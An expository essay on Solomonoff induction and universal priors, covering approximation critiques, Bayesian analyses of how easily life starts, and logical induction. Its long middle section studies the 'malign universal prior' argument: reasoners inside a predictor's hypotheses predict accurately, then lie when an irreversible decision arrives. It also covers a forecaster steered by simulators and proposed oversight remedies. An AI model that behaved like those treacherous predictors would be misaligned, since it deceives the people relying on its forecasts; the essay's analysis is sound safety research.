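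One could avoid this by accepting only approximations that agree about which sequences have zero probability. But they would then all exclude some of the same computable sequences, and the universal prior was attractive mainly because it excluded no computable sequence.

An advocate might say instead that the universal prior is her real prior and that she uses the approximation only to work out what it implies, much as an engineer who calculates with 3.14159 still has beliefs about π. Neth grants that this would escape the dilemma if someone could really have an incomputable prior, but doubts that any physical agent could. The engineer can work out how far 3.14159 is from π, whereas nobody can work out how far an approximate forecast is from the universal prior's. If everything an agent says and does follows from a computable prior, it is hard to see what would make the incomputable one hers.

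A more practical response is to average the approximations. If an agent gives equal weight to 1,000 of them, its total loss will never exceed that of the best one by more than 10 bits. In the example, averaging Ann's and Bob's methods would work well. Averaging keeps the useful part of the regret bound, but it can't help with a pattern that none of the 1,000 can learn, and somebody still has to choose which approximations to include.

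The dilemma is a problem for those who claim that the universal prior is objective and also want to use it, but not for subjectivists, who never expected all reasonable people to converge.

### The gold standard defence

In 1997 Solomonoff wrote that algorithmic probability, though incomputable, could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". Sterkenburg compares this with Jennifer Carr's 2021 defence of ideal epistemology, the study of how a reasoner without human limits should think. On Carr's view, norms of rationality can be worth having even if no bounded reasoner could satisfy them, because people can approximate them. Similarly, a program search approximates the universal prior M better when it is allowed more time and longer programs, and it would become M if these limits could grow for ever.

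Sterkenburg objected in March 2026 that any computable method counts as an approximation to some universal prior. For any such method, one can design a universal machine that runs it as the first program and gives all other programs much longer codes. With a low enough limit on program length, the approximation is exactly that method. This works for Laplace's rule and also for the method of someone who expects white ravens after a hundred black ones. The advice to approximate a universal prior therefore rules out no computable method.

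Advocates can reply by fixing the machine first. Relative to a given machine, some methods include more programs than others, and the white-raven method would presumably do badly on any ordinary machine. But advocates then need a reason to prefer ordinary machines, and the guarantees of the universal prior don't provide one, because they hold equally for every machine.

Even with the machine fixed, there is still a choice of which approximation to use. An approximation that gets closer in the long run can give worse forecasts along the way, as when the toy machine's estimate moved from 0.8 to 34 per cent on its way to 14. Sterkenburg adds that every computable approximation loses the universal reliability that made M seem ideal. He thinks the remaining advice is little more than to include as many hypotheses as possible, and that researchers would do better to examine the inductive bias of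 the methods they use.

If an ideal does not have to be computable, Sterkenburg also sees little reason to prefer M to the simple average of all computable forecasters. That average also learns every computable source, and its probabilities sum to one, unlike M's.

The universal prior is still useful as a benchmark in proofs. Because M's loss has a known bound, Filan and colleagues were able to show that penalizing slow programs, as the speed prior does, worsens the bound by only a logarithmic factor. This result specifies what the speed prior gives up, which general advice to approximate an ideal doesn't. But it doesn't show that a method closer to M is more rational. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, instead starts from a standard that a computable reasoner can meet.

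### Agents within their own hypotheses

AIXI can't be one of its own hypotheses, because it considers only environments that a program can simulate, and no program can simulate AIXI. If two AIXIs meet, each may therefore lack a hypothesis that correctly describes the other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) tries to solve this with agents whose hypotheses describe whole universes that include the agent itself, so that each agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. The paper's convergence results require a "grain of truth", meaning that the agent's hypotheses include the true universe. To meet this condition, the paper uses a reflective oracle, an imagined device that answers questions about what programs will do, even programs that consult the oracle. A program could ask the oracle whether it is more likely than not to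 print a 1 and then do the opposite, as in Putnam's recipe. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random, so that the program prints a 1 exactly half the time. With this device, the agents can consider every computable universe as well as universes that contain agents like themselves, and can form consistent predictions of one another. But the new ideal is still not computable, so Putnam's argument still applies to any program meant to approximate it.

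## Questions on which evidence cannot overrule the prior

No evidence can change the odds between two hypotheses that give every available observation the same probability, such as a real world and a perfect illusion of one. An agent that uses the universal prior gets these odds from program lengths.

One program could simulate a universe with the same laws everywhere, and another could simulate the same universe but with a boundary, far beyond anything people will ever observe, past which nothing exists. If specifying the boundary takes 10 extra bits, the second program starts with 1/1,024 of the weight of the first. Because both programs print the same observations, that ratio will be the same after a million years of astronomy. On another universal machine, every simulated space might have a boundary unless the program removes it, which could also take 10 bits. The odds would then be 1,024:1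 in favour of the boundary, and observations could not change them either.

The agent's forecasts would not reveal which universe it favoured, because the universal prior adds up the weights of all the programs that print the same data. Someone would have to inspect the programs and decide what sort of universe each one describes. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Wei Dai asks what the method implies about whether our universe has a creator. The theory has no rule for getting such an answer from a program.

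### What a good forecasting record can support

A prior that has predicted well on some questions may not deserve trust on others. A forecaster might have an excellent record on a million weather forecasts, yet swapping the weights her prior gives to the two programs above would change none of them, so her record supports both versions of the prior equally.

Questions that later observations will settle raise a similar problem. Two programs may make the same predictions until 2100 and then differ on one event. If the program with 1/1,024 of the other's weight is right, the forecaster loses about 10 bits on that event, which would hardly show in a record of a million forecasts.

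If short programs keep turning out to be right about weather, planets and chemistry, they are probably a good guide elsewhere, especially when the new question resembles the old ones. This record gives some support to the machine as a whole. But a second machine that ranks programs differently only where the record cannot distinguish them would have an identical record, so preferring the first machine would again require a prior over machines.

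### Is life on Earth evidence that life starts easily?

Scientists face this problem when they ask how easily life begins. Earth is the only planet on which anyone has found life, and the physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that finding it here is no evidence either way. People could only find themselves on a planet where life had begun, whether that happens on most suitable planets or almost none. Whitmire (2025) gives a Bayesian version of the argument in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, in which life on Earth has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, so the posterior equals the prior.

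Whitmire thinks Carter's argument would prevent any known fact from counting as evidence. After three heads in three tosses, one could equally say that the heads have already happened and so have a probability of 1 whether or not the coin is fair. He therefore uses the probability, before life began, that Earth would develop life. He takes this to be near 1 if life starts easily and below 1/10 if it doesn't, which gives a Bayes factor above 10. With equal priors, the probability that life starts easily is then at least about 91 per cent. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) accepts this reply to Carter.

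The comparison with the coin is imperfect because a person tossing it could have seen tails, whereas nobody could have observed a lifeless Earth. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) build this difference into the likelihood. They calculate the probability that a particular observer exists and is the one picked at random from all the observers in the universe. The number of observers cancels out, leaving the probability that at least one observer arises anywhere. With a million suitable planets, this probability is almost 1 whether the chance of observers arising on each planet is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000, and it becomes small only when that chance is well below one in a million.

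On this treatment Carter was nearly right, but the result depends on the random pick. Brewer and colleagues point out that without it, a person's mere existence would be strong evidence that life is abundant. There is no agreement on which treatment is correct, so even people with the same prior can disagree about the likelihoods here.

### Life's early start

Earth had oceans about 4.4 billion years ago, and life appeared within several hundred million years. If evolution needs billions of years to produce people, then people will only find themselves on planets where life started early, so life's early start on Earth may not show that life starts easily.

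Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, tried to measure how much evidence is left. They treat the origin of life as an event with a constant but unknown rate of λ per billion years, so the probability that life starts within a time t is 1 − e^(−λt). Let a be the longest that life can have taken to start on Earth, and b the longest it could have taken and still have led to people by now. The likelihood is the probability that life starts within a, given that it starts within b:

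P(early start | λ) = (1 − e^(−λa)) / (1 − e^(−λb))

In the "optimistic" case, a is 0.2 billion years and b is 3 billion. If λ is very high, the likelihood is close to 1. If λ is very low, it is a/b, or 1/15, because a single rare event is equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval. The early start therefore favours high rates over low ones by at most 15:1.

The evidence hardly distinguishes between low rates for the origin of life. A rate of 10^(−3), or roughly one origin for every 200 stars, has a likelihood of 0.0668, while a rate of 10^(−22), or roughly one origin in the observable universe, has a likelihood of 0.0667. An older fossil would lower both likelihoods by the same proportion.

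Spiegel and Turner compare three priors. One treats all rates up to 1,000 as equally probable. The other two cover rates from 0.001 to 1,000, and treat either all orders of magnitude or all average waiting times as equally probable. Their formula gives these results for the optimistic case:

| What the prior treats as equally probable | Probability that λ is below 1, before the evidence | After the evidence |
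|---|---|---|
| Rates | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Orders of magnitude | 50% | 9% |
| Waiting times | 99.9% | 99.4% |

Spiegel and Turner themselves report about 12 per cent for the second prior. The first and third priors nearly determine the answer before the evidence is considered. In 2002 Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis concluded from life's early start on Earth that life is probably common on Earth-like planets. Spiegel and Turner attributed that conclusion almost entirely to an implicit prior like the first.

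They prefer the second prior, because it expresses ignorance about even the rate's order of magnitude. But it still needs a lowest possible rate, and nobody knows what that should be. If the lowest rate is 10^(−11), about one origin of life per galaxy, the 9 per cent in the table becomes 24 per cent. If it is 10^(−22), the 9 per cent becomes 38 per cent.

Finding a second planet where life had started independently would be better evidence than life on Earth, because people had to find themselves on a planet with life but didn't have to find another. An independent start of life on Mars within half a billion years would be 100 million times more likely at a rate of 10^(−3) than at 10^(−11). Until someone makes such a discovery, the odds between those two rates remain almost exactly what they were in the prior.

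### Kipping's objective prior

Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, looks for results that people with very different priors could accept. He treats the time evolution takes to produce intelligence as a second unknown. He compares a scenario in which life starts almost at once with one in which it starts at a rate close to zero.

The calculation is short if evolution is slow. Let T be the time for which Earth can support intelligent life, about 5.3 billion years, and let d be the time from the first oceans to the first evidence of life. If life is also slow to start, all pairs of waiting times that fit into T are equally likely. Plotted against each other, they fill a triangle of area T²/2. The dates known for Earth fix each waiting time to within d, which is a square of area d², so the likelihood is 2d²/T². If life starts at once,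 only the second waiting time is uncertain, and the likelihood is d/T. The Bayes factor in favour of a fast start is therefore

(d/T) / (2d²/T²) = T / (2d)

Faster evolution would only raise this figure, so Kipping reports it as a minimum.

| Earliest evidence of life | Age in billions of years | d in billions of years | Bayes factor for a fast start, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microfossils in Australia | 3.465 | 0.939 | 2.8 |
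| Fossil microbial mounds in Greenland | 3.7 | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| Carbon in ancient zircon crystals (disputed) | 4.1 | 0.304 | 8.7 |
| Last common ancestor of all living things | 4.2 | 0.204 | 13 |

The last row comes from Kipping's *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025). He notes that this date is the first to pass a Bayes factor of 10, the usual threshold for "strong" evidence. Researchers estimated the date from differences between genes, calibrated with fossils and isotopes. *The unreasonable likelihood of being* (2025) calls the result surprising because the organism already had a metabolism like that of modern microbes and lived among other species. Kipping accepts that the date may not survive scrutiny, and that life could still be rare if few planets resemble the early Earth.

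These Bayes factors don't depend on a prior over rates, because each scenario fixes the rate at an extreme. But a Bayes factor equals the posterior odds only if the two scenarios start out equally probable, as Kipping says in the earlier paper. Someone who began with odds of 1,000:1 in favor of a slow start would still favor it by about 77:1 after a Bayes factor of 13 against it.

For calculations that do need a prior over rates, Kipping uses Jeffreys's prior on the fraction of times that life would start if Earth's history were repeated. He calls it objective because it favours neither high nor low fractions and needs no arbitrary limits. It still strongly disfavours very low rates, giving a probability of about 1 in 200,000 to λ being below 10^(−11), whereas Spiegel and Turner's preferred prior gives 44 per cent if its lower limit is 10^(−22). Jaynes recommended a different prior for complete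 ignorance, which puts far more weight on the extremes, but Kipping rejects it because its probabilities do not add up to one.

Brewer and colleagues found that Kipping's likelihood is compatible with one that Brewer proposed in 2008. Kipping counts the present date as evidence, while Brewer had taken it as given. Brewer and colleagues also add a factor for the existence of any observers. In a simplified version with a 10-billion-year window, in which life starts after half a billion years, the best-fitting rate makes the evidence only about seven times as likely as very low rates do, although rates so low that nobody would be expected to exist anywhere do worse. They conclude that life's early start does not rule out low rates. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) likewise finds that Kipping's 2020 analysis reduced the uncertainty but did not end it.

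### A device that no program can match

The universal prior gives some hypotheses zero probability. Suppose an alien hands over a device and claims that it can determine, for any program, whether that program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this, so no program can output the device's infinite list of answers, and the universal prior gives that list a probability of zero. This example comes from the discussion below Dai's post. Dai's own example is a device that recognises every truth of a more powerful logic, which would defeat a version of Solomonoff induction based on that logic. Dai thinks that people would give such a claim a small but positive probability, and that a correct theory of induction should do the same.

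The usual reply is that people only ever see finitely many answers, and any finite list can be printed by some program. Storing a million answers would take about a million bits, but a much shorter program can print them. It stores only how many of the first million programs eventually stop, which takes at most 20 bits. It runs those programs side by side until that many have stopped, and can then conclude that the rest never will. Apart from a fixed number of bits for the program's instructions, the universal prior therefore loses at most 20 bits on a million answers, while guessing would lose a million.

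The reply therefore works for forecasting but not for the question of whether the device is always right. Every imitation eventually goes wrong, and the universal prior gives zero probability to the device never making a mistake, however many answers it gets right. A person who initially gave the device a one-in-a-billion chance of being genuine could become almost certain that it was, and would lose no more than 30 bits over an endless series of correct answers. The universal prior's loss would grow without limit, though very slowly.

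People would have trouble confirming the claim too. They can confirm that a program stops by running it, but no amount of running can confirm that a program never stops. One commenter points out that for some Turing machines with only six internal states, the answer depends on unsolved mathematical problems. A perfect device and one that errs only on answers nobody can check would look the same, so the prior would again determine the odds between them.

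Another commenter proposes to assume that physics contains nothing uncomputable. This assumption may well be true, but the universal prior treats it as certain before any evidence. Dai doubts that a broader prior would solve the problem. For any prior P, some number can be described as the smallest to which P gives less than some tiny probability. Dai argues that this number deserves more probability than P gives it because the description is short. Others reply that a description shouldn't raise a number's probability if nobody can compute the number from it.

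### One prior for every question

The disagreement about the origin of life is a good argument for using a single prior everywhere. Someone free to choose among the three priors in Spiegel and Turner's comparison can get almost any answer, and may not notice that they have made a choice. A universal prior on a machine chosen in advance removes this freedom. The same program lengths apply to the origin of life, the edge of the universe and next week's weather, so nobody can demand simplicity on one question and waive it on another. Critics can also find all the assumptions in the definition of the machine.

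These advantages depend on working out what the prior implies, which nobody can do exactly. In practice, people judge which of two hypotheses would be easier to program, and their tastes can influence that judgement. A figure such as 1,024:1 may reflect only which instructions the machine's designer happened to make short, although it looks like a measurement. When questions are hard to test, nobody may ever discover that the machine was a poor choice. A fixed prior may also cause the same error on all of these questions, whereas errors from priors chosen case by case may partly cancel.

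Choosing a prior in advance protects people from favouring the answer they want, but it does not make the answer right. They can get most of that protection without a universal prior by publishing their prior for a particular question before they do the calculation.

### Sensitivity analysis

A partial remedy is sensitivity analysis, which means repeating the calculation with several priors and reporting which conclusions hold under all of them. Spiegel and Turner did this with three kinds of prior, three lower limits on the rate λ and four sets of dates. Even if life had started within 10 million years, for which there is no direct evidence, the lower limit would still matter. Under their preferred prior, it would hardly affect the median estimate of λ, but the value that λ exceeds with 95 per cent probability could be made arbitrarily small by lowering the limit. A best guess that life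 is fairly common is therefore much more robust than confidence that it isn't extremely rare.

Readers can also calculate how strong a prior would have to be to outweigh the evidence, and compare that with their own. With Kipping's factor of 13, anyone whose prior odds on a slow start were above 13:1 should still think a slow start more likely than a fast one.

The natural test for the universal prior is to vary the machine. Suppose that switching among the machines under consideration can change the difference in length between two programs by up to 20 bits in either direction. The odds against a boundary at the edge of the universe, originally 1,024:1, then range from about a billion to one down to 1:1,024. This range is wide enough to show that the original figure depended almost entirely on the choice of machine.

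Someone still has to decide which priors to include in the analysis. If it includes every coherent prior, hardly any conclusion will hold under all of them, and if it includes only a few similar ones, a weak conclusion will look robust. The analysis also cannot show which prior in the range is right, so a person who has to act on the answer still needs a reason to choose one or a rule for acting on the whole range.

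## When the best predicting program contains a reasoner

The programs compared so far print the data by modelling the process that produces them. A program could also print the data because it contains someone who works out what they will be. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that a universal prior may end up relying on such programs. He introduced the idea with a clumsy programming language in which programmers must type every character ten times. A universal prior can use this language, but the shortest program that prints complicated data may then be one that builds an interpreter for a better language and runs a short program in it.

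In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu (2020) imagines a version of Python with this defect. Python's exec command runs quoted text as a program, and quoted text is exempt from the repetition. A program of 1,000 letters would take 10,000 characters typed in full, but only about 1,044 as quoted text after exec. Nearly all the shortest programs of any substantial length would therefore be ordinary Python run through exec. If the modified language had security features that ordinary Python lacks, those programs would bypass them.

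According to Christiano, a belief about the world can appear in a universal prior directly, through a simple program that models the world, or indirectly, through a program containing another prior that gives weight to that model. The inner prior might just be a better programming language, or it might belong to a reasoner with opinions about which worlds are likely. Christiano sees no sharp line between direct and indirect hypotheses, but a reasoner, unlike a programming language, may have aims.

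### Why a reasoner might have a better prior

Christiano thinks an intelligent agent could improve on random programs before seeing any data. His main example is "I think, therefore I am". Most programs describe worlds without observers, or read their output from a place with no observer, such as the inside of a star. Someone about to make a decision can ignore these programs and consider only worlds that explain why she exists and in which her choice matters. If the remaining programs have a combined weight of one in a billion, ignoring the rest multiplies the weight of each remaining program by a billion, a gain of about 30 bits. She could also ask which ways of describing a world make the most sense, instead of accepting the language she was given.

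This part of the argument changed Wyeth's mind, as he explains in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). He had assumed that the universal prior was a sound standard of reasoning, so people should take seriously any strange possibility to which it gave substantial weight. But Solomonoff induction treats its data as a string arriving from outside the world, and gives no special weight to the hypothesis that the predictor is a computer somewhere inside the world. People would take that hypothesis for granted, and a reasoner who does so has an advantage.

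Exploiting this gap may not require a reasoner. A short program might directly specify the universal prior with a restriction to data on which someone bases an important decision. Such a program would have no aims and no motive to mislead anyone. Christiano replies that defining a programming language within itself usually takes far more bits than specifying the simplest universes one can write in it, so it takes fewer bits to specify a world whose inhabitants work out the restriction for themselves. Critics respond that the inhabitants face the same overhead in another form. Much of the dispute is about which of these descriptions is shorter, and the estimates on both sides are guesses.

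### From simple worlds to manipulated forecasts

In 2016 Christiano argued that the universal prior is "malign", meaning that reasoners inside its programs could control its forecasts for their own ends. Xu goes through the argument in steps, starting with the premise that very short programs can simulate whole universes. His example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Programmers competing to write the shortest version have produced programs of 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu takes the shortest, which he counts as 4 bytes of information. He adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an eight-by-eight square and 2 bytes to specify which cell to read and when, then rounds the total up to about 16 bytes, or 128 bits.

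The starting pattern is the least certain part of this estimate. An eight-by-eight square has 2^64 possible patterns, and nobody knows whether any of them would give rise to intelligent life. Xu estimates 10 to 1,000 bytes for a universe with reasoners in it.

The next premise is that life in such a universe would evolve, spread and come to control much of it. The universal prior has no penalty for running time, so the simulation can continue for as long as this takes. The inhabitants could then discover that their laws of physics are simple and conclude that universal priors elsewhere give weight to what they do. Some of them might want to influence other worlds. They would look for cells that a short program would be likely to read as its output, such as those near the starting pattern. They would then use those cells to send predictions of data that someone in another world is trying to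 forecast.

The reasoners inside such a program have to predict accurately at first, because wrong predictions would make the program lose its weight. Once an important decision depends on the next forecast, they can send whichever answer suits them. This can happen even if only one simple world behaves this way, as long as the program that uses it to predict the data is shorter than the programs that predict the data directly.

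### The comparison in bits

The indirect program outweighs the direct one, after both have printed the data so far, if

simple world + output channel + decision to take part + reasoners' log loss on our data < our laws of physics + location of our data

with every term in bits. The log loss is that of the reasoners' own prior. Their decision to take part costs bits because only some worlds would make it: if one in a million does, the cost is 20 bits. Any pure chance in the data costs both sides the same, so it cancels out.

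The numbers in this example are invented:

| What has to be specified | Direct program | Indirect program |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoners' world | – | 200 |
| Its output channel | – | 40 |
| The decision to take part | – | 20 |
| Our laws of physics | 300 | 300 |
| The location of our data | 500 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 760 |

For the indirect program, the fourth and fifth rows together are the reasoners' log loss. The reasoners save nothing on our laws but 300 bits on the location, because the direct program has to pick out a record, such as one camera's, from all the places and times in our universe, while the reasoners consider only records that matter to somebody's decision. The indirect program's total is therefore 40 bits lower, which gives odds of about a trillion to one in its favour. If the reasoners saved only 250 bits on the location, its total would be 10 bits higher, and the odds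 would be 1,024:1 in favour of the direct program. The inequality shows what the argument needs but not whether it succeeds, since real estimates of these quantities are uncertain by far more than 50 bits.

Xu guesses that reasoners can save 30 to 40 bits by concentrating on users whose universal machine happens to make the reasoners' world simple (between one in a million and one in a billion) and by ignoring all but the one decision in a thousand that is important. This is much less than the 128 bits he estimates for the Game of Life world, so most of the saving would have to come from the location. Xu also guesses that it takes at least a megabyte of information to pick out an important decision made with a particular universal prior. Every successful program has to account for that megabyte, so whether this leaves room for a world of 1,000 bytes depends on how many fewer bits the reasoners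 need to do so.

Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, has a version in which the complexity of the physical laws doesn't affect the comparison. Suppose the reasoners' universe has the same physics as ours but different starting conditions, and its inhabitants build a trillion physical replicas of our planet with hidden machinery for interfering at crucial moments. A program that reads its data from one of the replicas needs the same laws as a program that reads them from the real planet, and a pointer of roughly the same length. Each replica then has about as much weight as the original, so together they outweigh it by about a trillion to one. This assumes that civilizations like ours fairly often go on to build such replicas. If only one in a trillion did, the advantage would disappear.

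### Wrong only when it matters

A program that predicts correctly for a million bits and then predicts falsely need not be longer than one that always predicts correctly. The toy program "print ten 0s, then 1s for ever" does need extra length, because it has to state the switch. But the reasoners' program contains no instruction to lie. It specifies a world whose people choose to predict accurately until a lie would benefit them.

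The regret bound limits the damage. In the invented example, the universal prior's total loss cannot exceed the direct program's 800 bits, as long as that program keeps predicting correctly. The prior has already lost about 760 bits by the time the reasoners are in the lead. The remaining 40 allow at most 40 more forecasts that give the correct bit a probability below one half. A single confident lie could use up all 40 bits, and the direct program would then take over. This would hardly matter for weather forecasts, but one lie may be enough to do permanent damage when a decision cannot be reversed.

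The bound also covers only answers that later appear in the data. If nobody ever learns the truth, false answers don't count against the reasoners, however many they give. Christiano worries about these questions even when the reasoners aren't hostile. A reasoner with simple goals might predict well wherever its goals require it but have a poor prior about everything else, because it never needed a better one. Its record would look as good as that of a reasoner whose prior people would trust.

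### Objections to the argument

The universal prior does not penalize programs for the computation they use, but people who simulate other worlds have to use computing power they could devote to things they value at home. Xu replies that the same computation could help them influence many worlds, and that people in universes with abundant computing power could study simpler universes using little of it. He concedes that they would need more computing power if the data depended on small details of history, since the simulation would have to be very precise.

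Reasoners with opposite aims might also cancel out each other's influence. But the simplest world of reasoners may far outweigh its rivals, and few others may care about the same decision. Even 100 equally strong rivals could each decide to interfere with a probability of 1 per cent. Each would then lose less than 7 bits and get, on average, a hundredth of the influence at stake. They might instead agree on a compromise without communicating, by working out what the others would accept. These replies require the reasoners to know a good deal about one another.

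The inhabitants of a simulated world can't observe where the program reads its output, because the output has no effect on them. They may also be unable to control the simplest channels. For example, a program that reads one cell of the Game of Life from the first step will have printed a great deal before any life exists. Christiano points out that direct programs have the same problem, because a camera's record also begins at an odd place and time. The reasoners can use many channels at once, and they need to control only one whose description is short compared with the camera's. Critics doubt that the reasoners could do better than guess, and a guess that is right one time in a million is equivalent to adding 20 bits to the program's length.

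*Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (nostalgebraist, 2024) raises a different difficulty. Reasoners inside a program can influence the universal prior, but no program can compute that prior, so they cannot simulate its users to work out what those users will do. They could simulate people who use a computable substitute, but a practical substitute would favour fast programs. It would give the reasoners almost no weight, because their program has to run a whole universe before it predicts anything and is therefore extremely slow.

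Self-reference makes this harder. If a person's prediction method runs the reasoners' world as one of its programs, a full simulation of that person contains a copy of the reasoners running the same simulation. The simulated reasoners always lag behind the real ones, so by the time the simulation reached the moment when the person reads their message, that moment would already be in the real reasoners' past.

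A commenter answered that influence doesn't require a full simulation. One of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals officials will trust, and exploit the weaknesses of the other nine, without building a copy of the government. In reply, nostalgebraist compared the problem to the flow of air around a wing. A thin layer of air next to the surface greatly affects the forces on the wing, so a theory that omits it gets those forces badly wrong. The gap between the universal prior and a good approximation may matter in the same way. The comparison with experts also understates the difficulty of the reasoners' task, because every vague forecast they make before the important one adds to their log loss.

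Wyeth finds no obvious logical error in the argument, but he guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice. He argues that the reasoners' universe would have to be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, since a program may need many bits to point to a very late moment. Its inhabitants would need enormous computing power and would have to care a great deal about other worlds, and he suspects that caring so much is a philosophical mistake. He also notes that few moments have short descriptions, so pivotal ones become rare as time goes on. A forecaster who has seen many of them pass without interference should eventually stop expecting it, although this could take many years.

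Most of this debate consists of informal posts on the online forum LessWrong. The forum's index *Malign Prior Arguments* lists ten of them, published between 2018 and 2025.

### Learners with limited time

Xu allows that the universal prior's faults might not matter in the real world, since nobody can run it. A speed prior would also heavily penalize any program that must run long enough for life to evolve. But Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, has argued that fast programs could be malign too. For example, the fastest way to sort images might be to search for a neural network that does it and use the first good one found. Requiring that network to be fast as well could lengthen the search and slow the whole program, so the network may have enough time to pursue aims of its own.

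Two commenters on Wyeth's post disagreed about a simple computable version of Solomonoff induction, which considers only programs below a fixed length and running time. One pointed out that it keeps a form of the regret bound. The other objected that the time limit would exclude any full simulation of our universe. The best remaining program might then be an efficient reasoner with its own prior, and the regret bound would allow it to wait any length of time before making a false prediction. This commenter said they might pay $400 for a convincing explanation of why the bound rules that out.

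In a review of Xu's post, Vanessa Kosoy argued that the threat does not depend on the details of Solomonoff induction. It requires a learner that prefers simple explanations, forms hypotheses about its own stream of observations, and is clever enough to work out what other civilizations would do. A commenter replied that people rarely let such abstract reasoning override what they directly observe. That habit may be sensible, but a learner that strictly follows its prior won't have it unless someone builds it in.

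Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes the argument without the universal prior or any other incomputable prior. In his example, humanity asks a superintelligent forecaster whether humanity's president will later approve of going to war with an alien neighbour or of giving in to the neighbour's demands. The forecaster reasons that simulations of such moments take little compute and probably outnumber real ones. Whoever runs the simulations can make the president appear to approve of whichever choice they prefer, so the forecaster predicts approval for that choice. The humans lose territory even though the forecaster honestly reports what it expects to observe. The argument does require the forecaster to be confident that it is in a simulation and able to guess what the simulators want.

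### Possible remedies

Matolcsi argues that the trouble in that story comes from asking for probabilities when the stakes are so unequal. Suppose the odds are 1,000:1 that the decision is made in a simulation, but a million times as much depends on the decision if the world is real. The real case should then count 1,000 times as much as the simulated one in the choice between war and peace. People who bet this way would mostly act as if their world were real, whatever probability they gave to that. But the method requires someone to judge the stakes, and it doesn't help a person who only wants to know what is true.

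Xu considers choosing the universal machine at random, for instance by deriving it from minute details of recent history. If reasoners could not predict which machine someone would use, they could not focus on the users who give them the most weight. That might remove the 20 to 30 bits he attributes to this advantage, but not any bits they save on specifying the location. Reasoners in a universe with enough computing power might also simulate the history and predict the machine anyway. Xu also notes that if everyone avoided universal priors for fear of manipulation, nobody would have a reason to manipulate them.

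In a more developed proposal by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda, a learner imitates a human demonstrator. It keeps a set of leading hypotheses about what the human would do and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them gives it, instead of averaging them. The rest of the time it asks the human to act. If one hypothesis gives "approve" and "reject" probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent and another gives them 20 and 80, the learner approves 20 per cent of the time, rejects 10 per cent of the time and asks 70 per cent of the time. As long as the set contains an accurate model of the human, a malign hypothesis cannot make the learner take any action with a higher probability than that model gives it. It can only make the learner ask more often, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that requests for help become rare over time.

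The learner must decide how improbable a hypothesis can be and still stay in the set. In the invented example, the reasoners lead by a trillion to one, so a set that excludes hypotheses that far behind would lose the accurate model. A more inclusive set would keep it, but would also keep many poor hypotheses, so the learner would ask for help for far longer. Kosoy raised this objection to a similar idea. She argued that a cautious enough learner would pause constantly, while one that tolerates some disagreement would side with the malign hypotheses if their lead is as large as she expects. The proposal also needs a human who is available and knows what to do, which is least likely on the hard-to-test questions that worried Christiano.

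Christiano said in 2020 that, after trying many ways to work around the wrong prior, he now preferred to give the system a better one from the start. He hoped the system could learn this prior with human help. A reasoner inside the system would then have no advantage to exploit. The outer prior would only need to be good enough that nothing the system could find within its limits would predictably do better.

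## Reasoning without a single complete prior

The ideal inductive agent knows everything that follows logically from its beliefs, has a full list of hypotheses from the start, and gives each hypothesis an exact probability. No person or machine does any of these things, and researchers have developed separate theories of how to reason without each one.

### Uncertainty about mathematics

Assigning a probability of about 10 per cent to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 violates the probability axioms, though it seems sensible for someone who doesn't know the digit. Under the axioms, a claim must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, and every claim implies every mathematical truth. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a person who obeys the axioms must be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen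 and colleagues, 2016) uses this example and traces recognition of the problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950.

Suppose a person who hasn't calculated a digit gives a probability of 10 per cent to its being a 7. A bookmaker who has calculated it, and knows that it isn't a 7, can charge her 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it is. The betting argument for the axioms seems to show that her probability is therefore irrational. But he could cheat her in the same way with a coin he had already seen land, even though her uncertainty about the coin would be reasonable. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking argued for a weaker rule, roughly that a person's probabilities have to respect only the logical relations she knows about, which allows her to be uncertain about the digit until she calculates it.

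In 1980, Clark Glymour raised a related difficulty that philosophers call the problem of old evidence. Physicists counted the anomaly in Mercury's orbit as strong evidence for Einstein's theory of general relativity, even though they already knew about the anomaly when he proposed the theory. But if a person is already certain of an observation, it has a probability of 1 under every hypothesis she takes seriously. The Bayes factor is then 1, so the observation cannot support a new theory.

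Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) applied Hacking's idea to this problem. On his account, confidence in the theory rises because the scientist discovers that it implies the anomaly. Suppose a physicist gives a new theory a probability of 10 per cent. She thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of turning out to imply the known anomaly if it is true, and a 5 per cent chance if it is false. When she completes the derivation, the Bayes factor is 12, so her odds rise from 1:9 to 12:9, or a probability of about 57 per cent.

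The figures of 60 and 5 per cent are also priors, about a question of logic. Garrabrant and colleagues object that relaxing the axioms until someone finds a proof does not settle which probabilities to use before then.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* treats probabilities as prices in an imagined market. Every mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability for that sentence. Each day a slow process publishes more theorems. On day n, for example, it might publish everything that has a proof of at most n characters.

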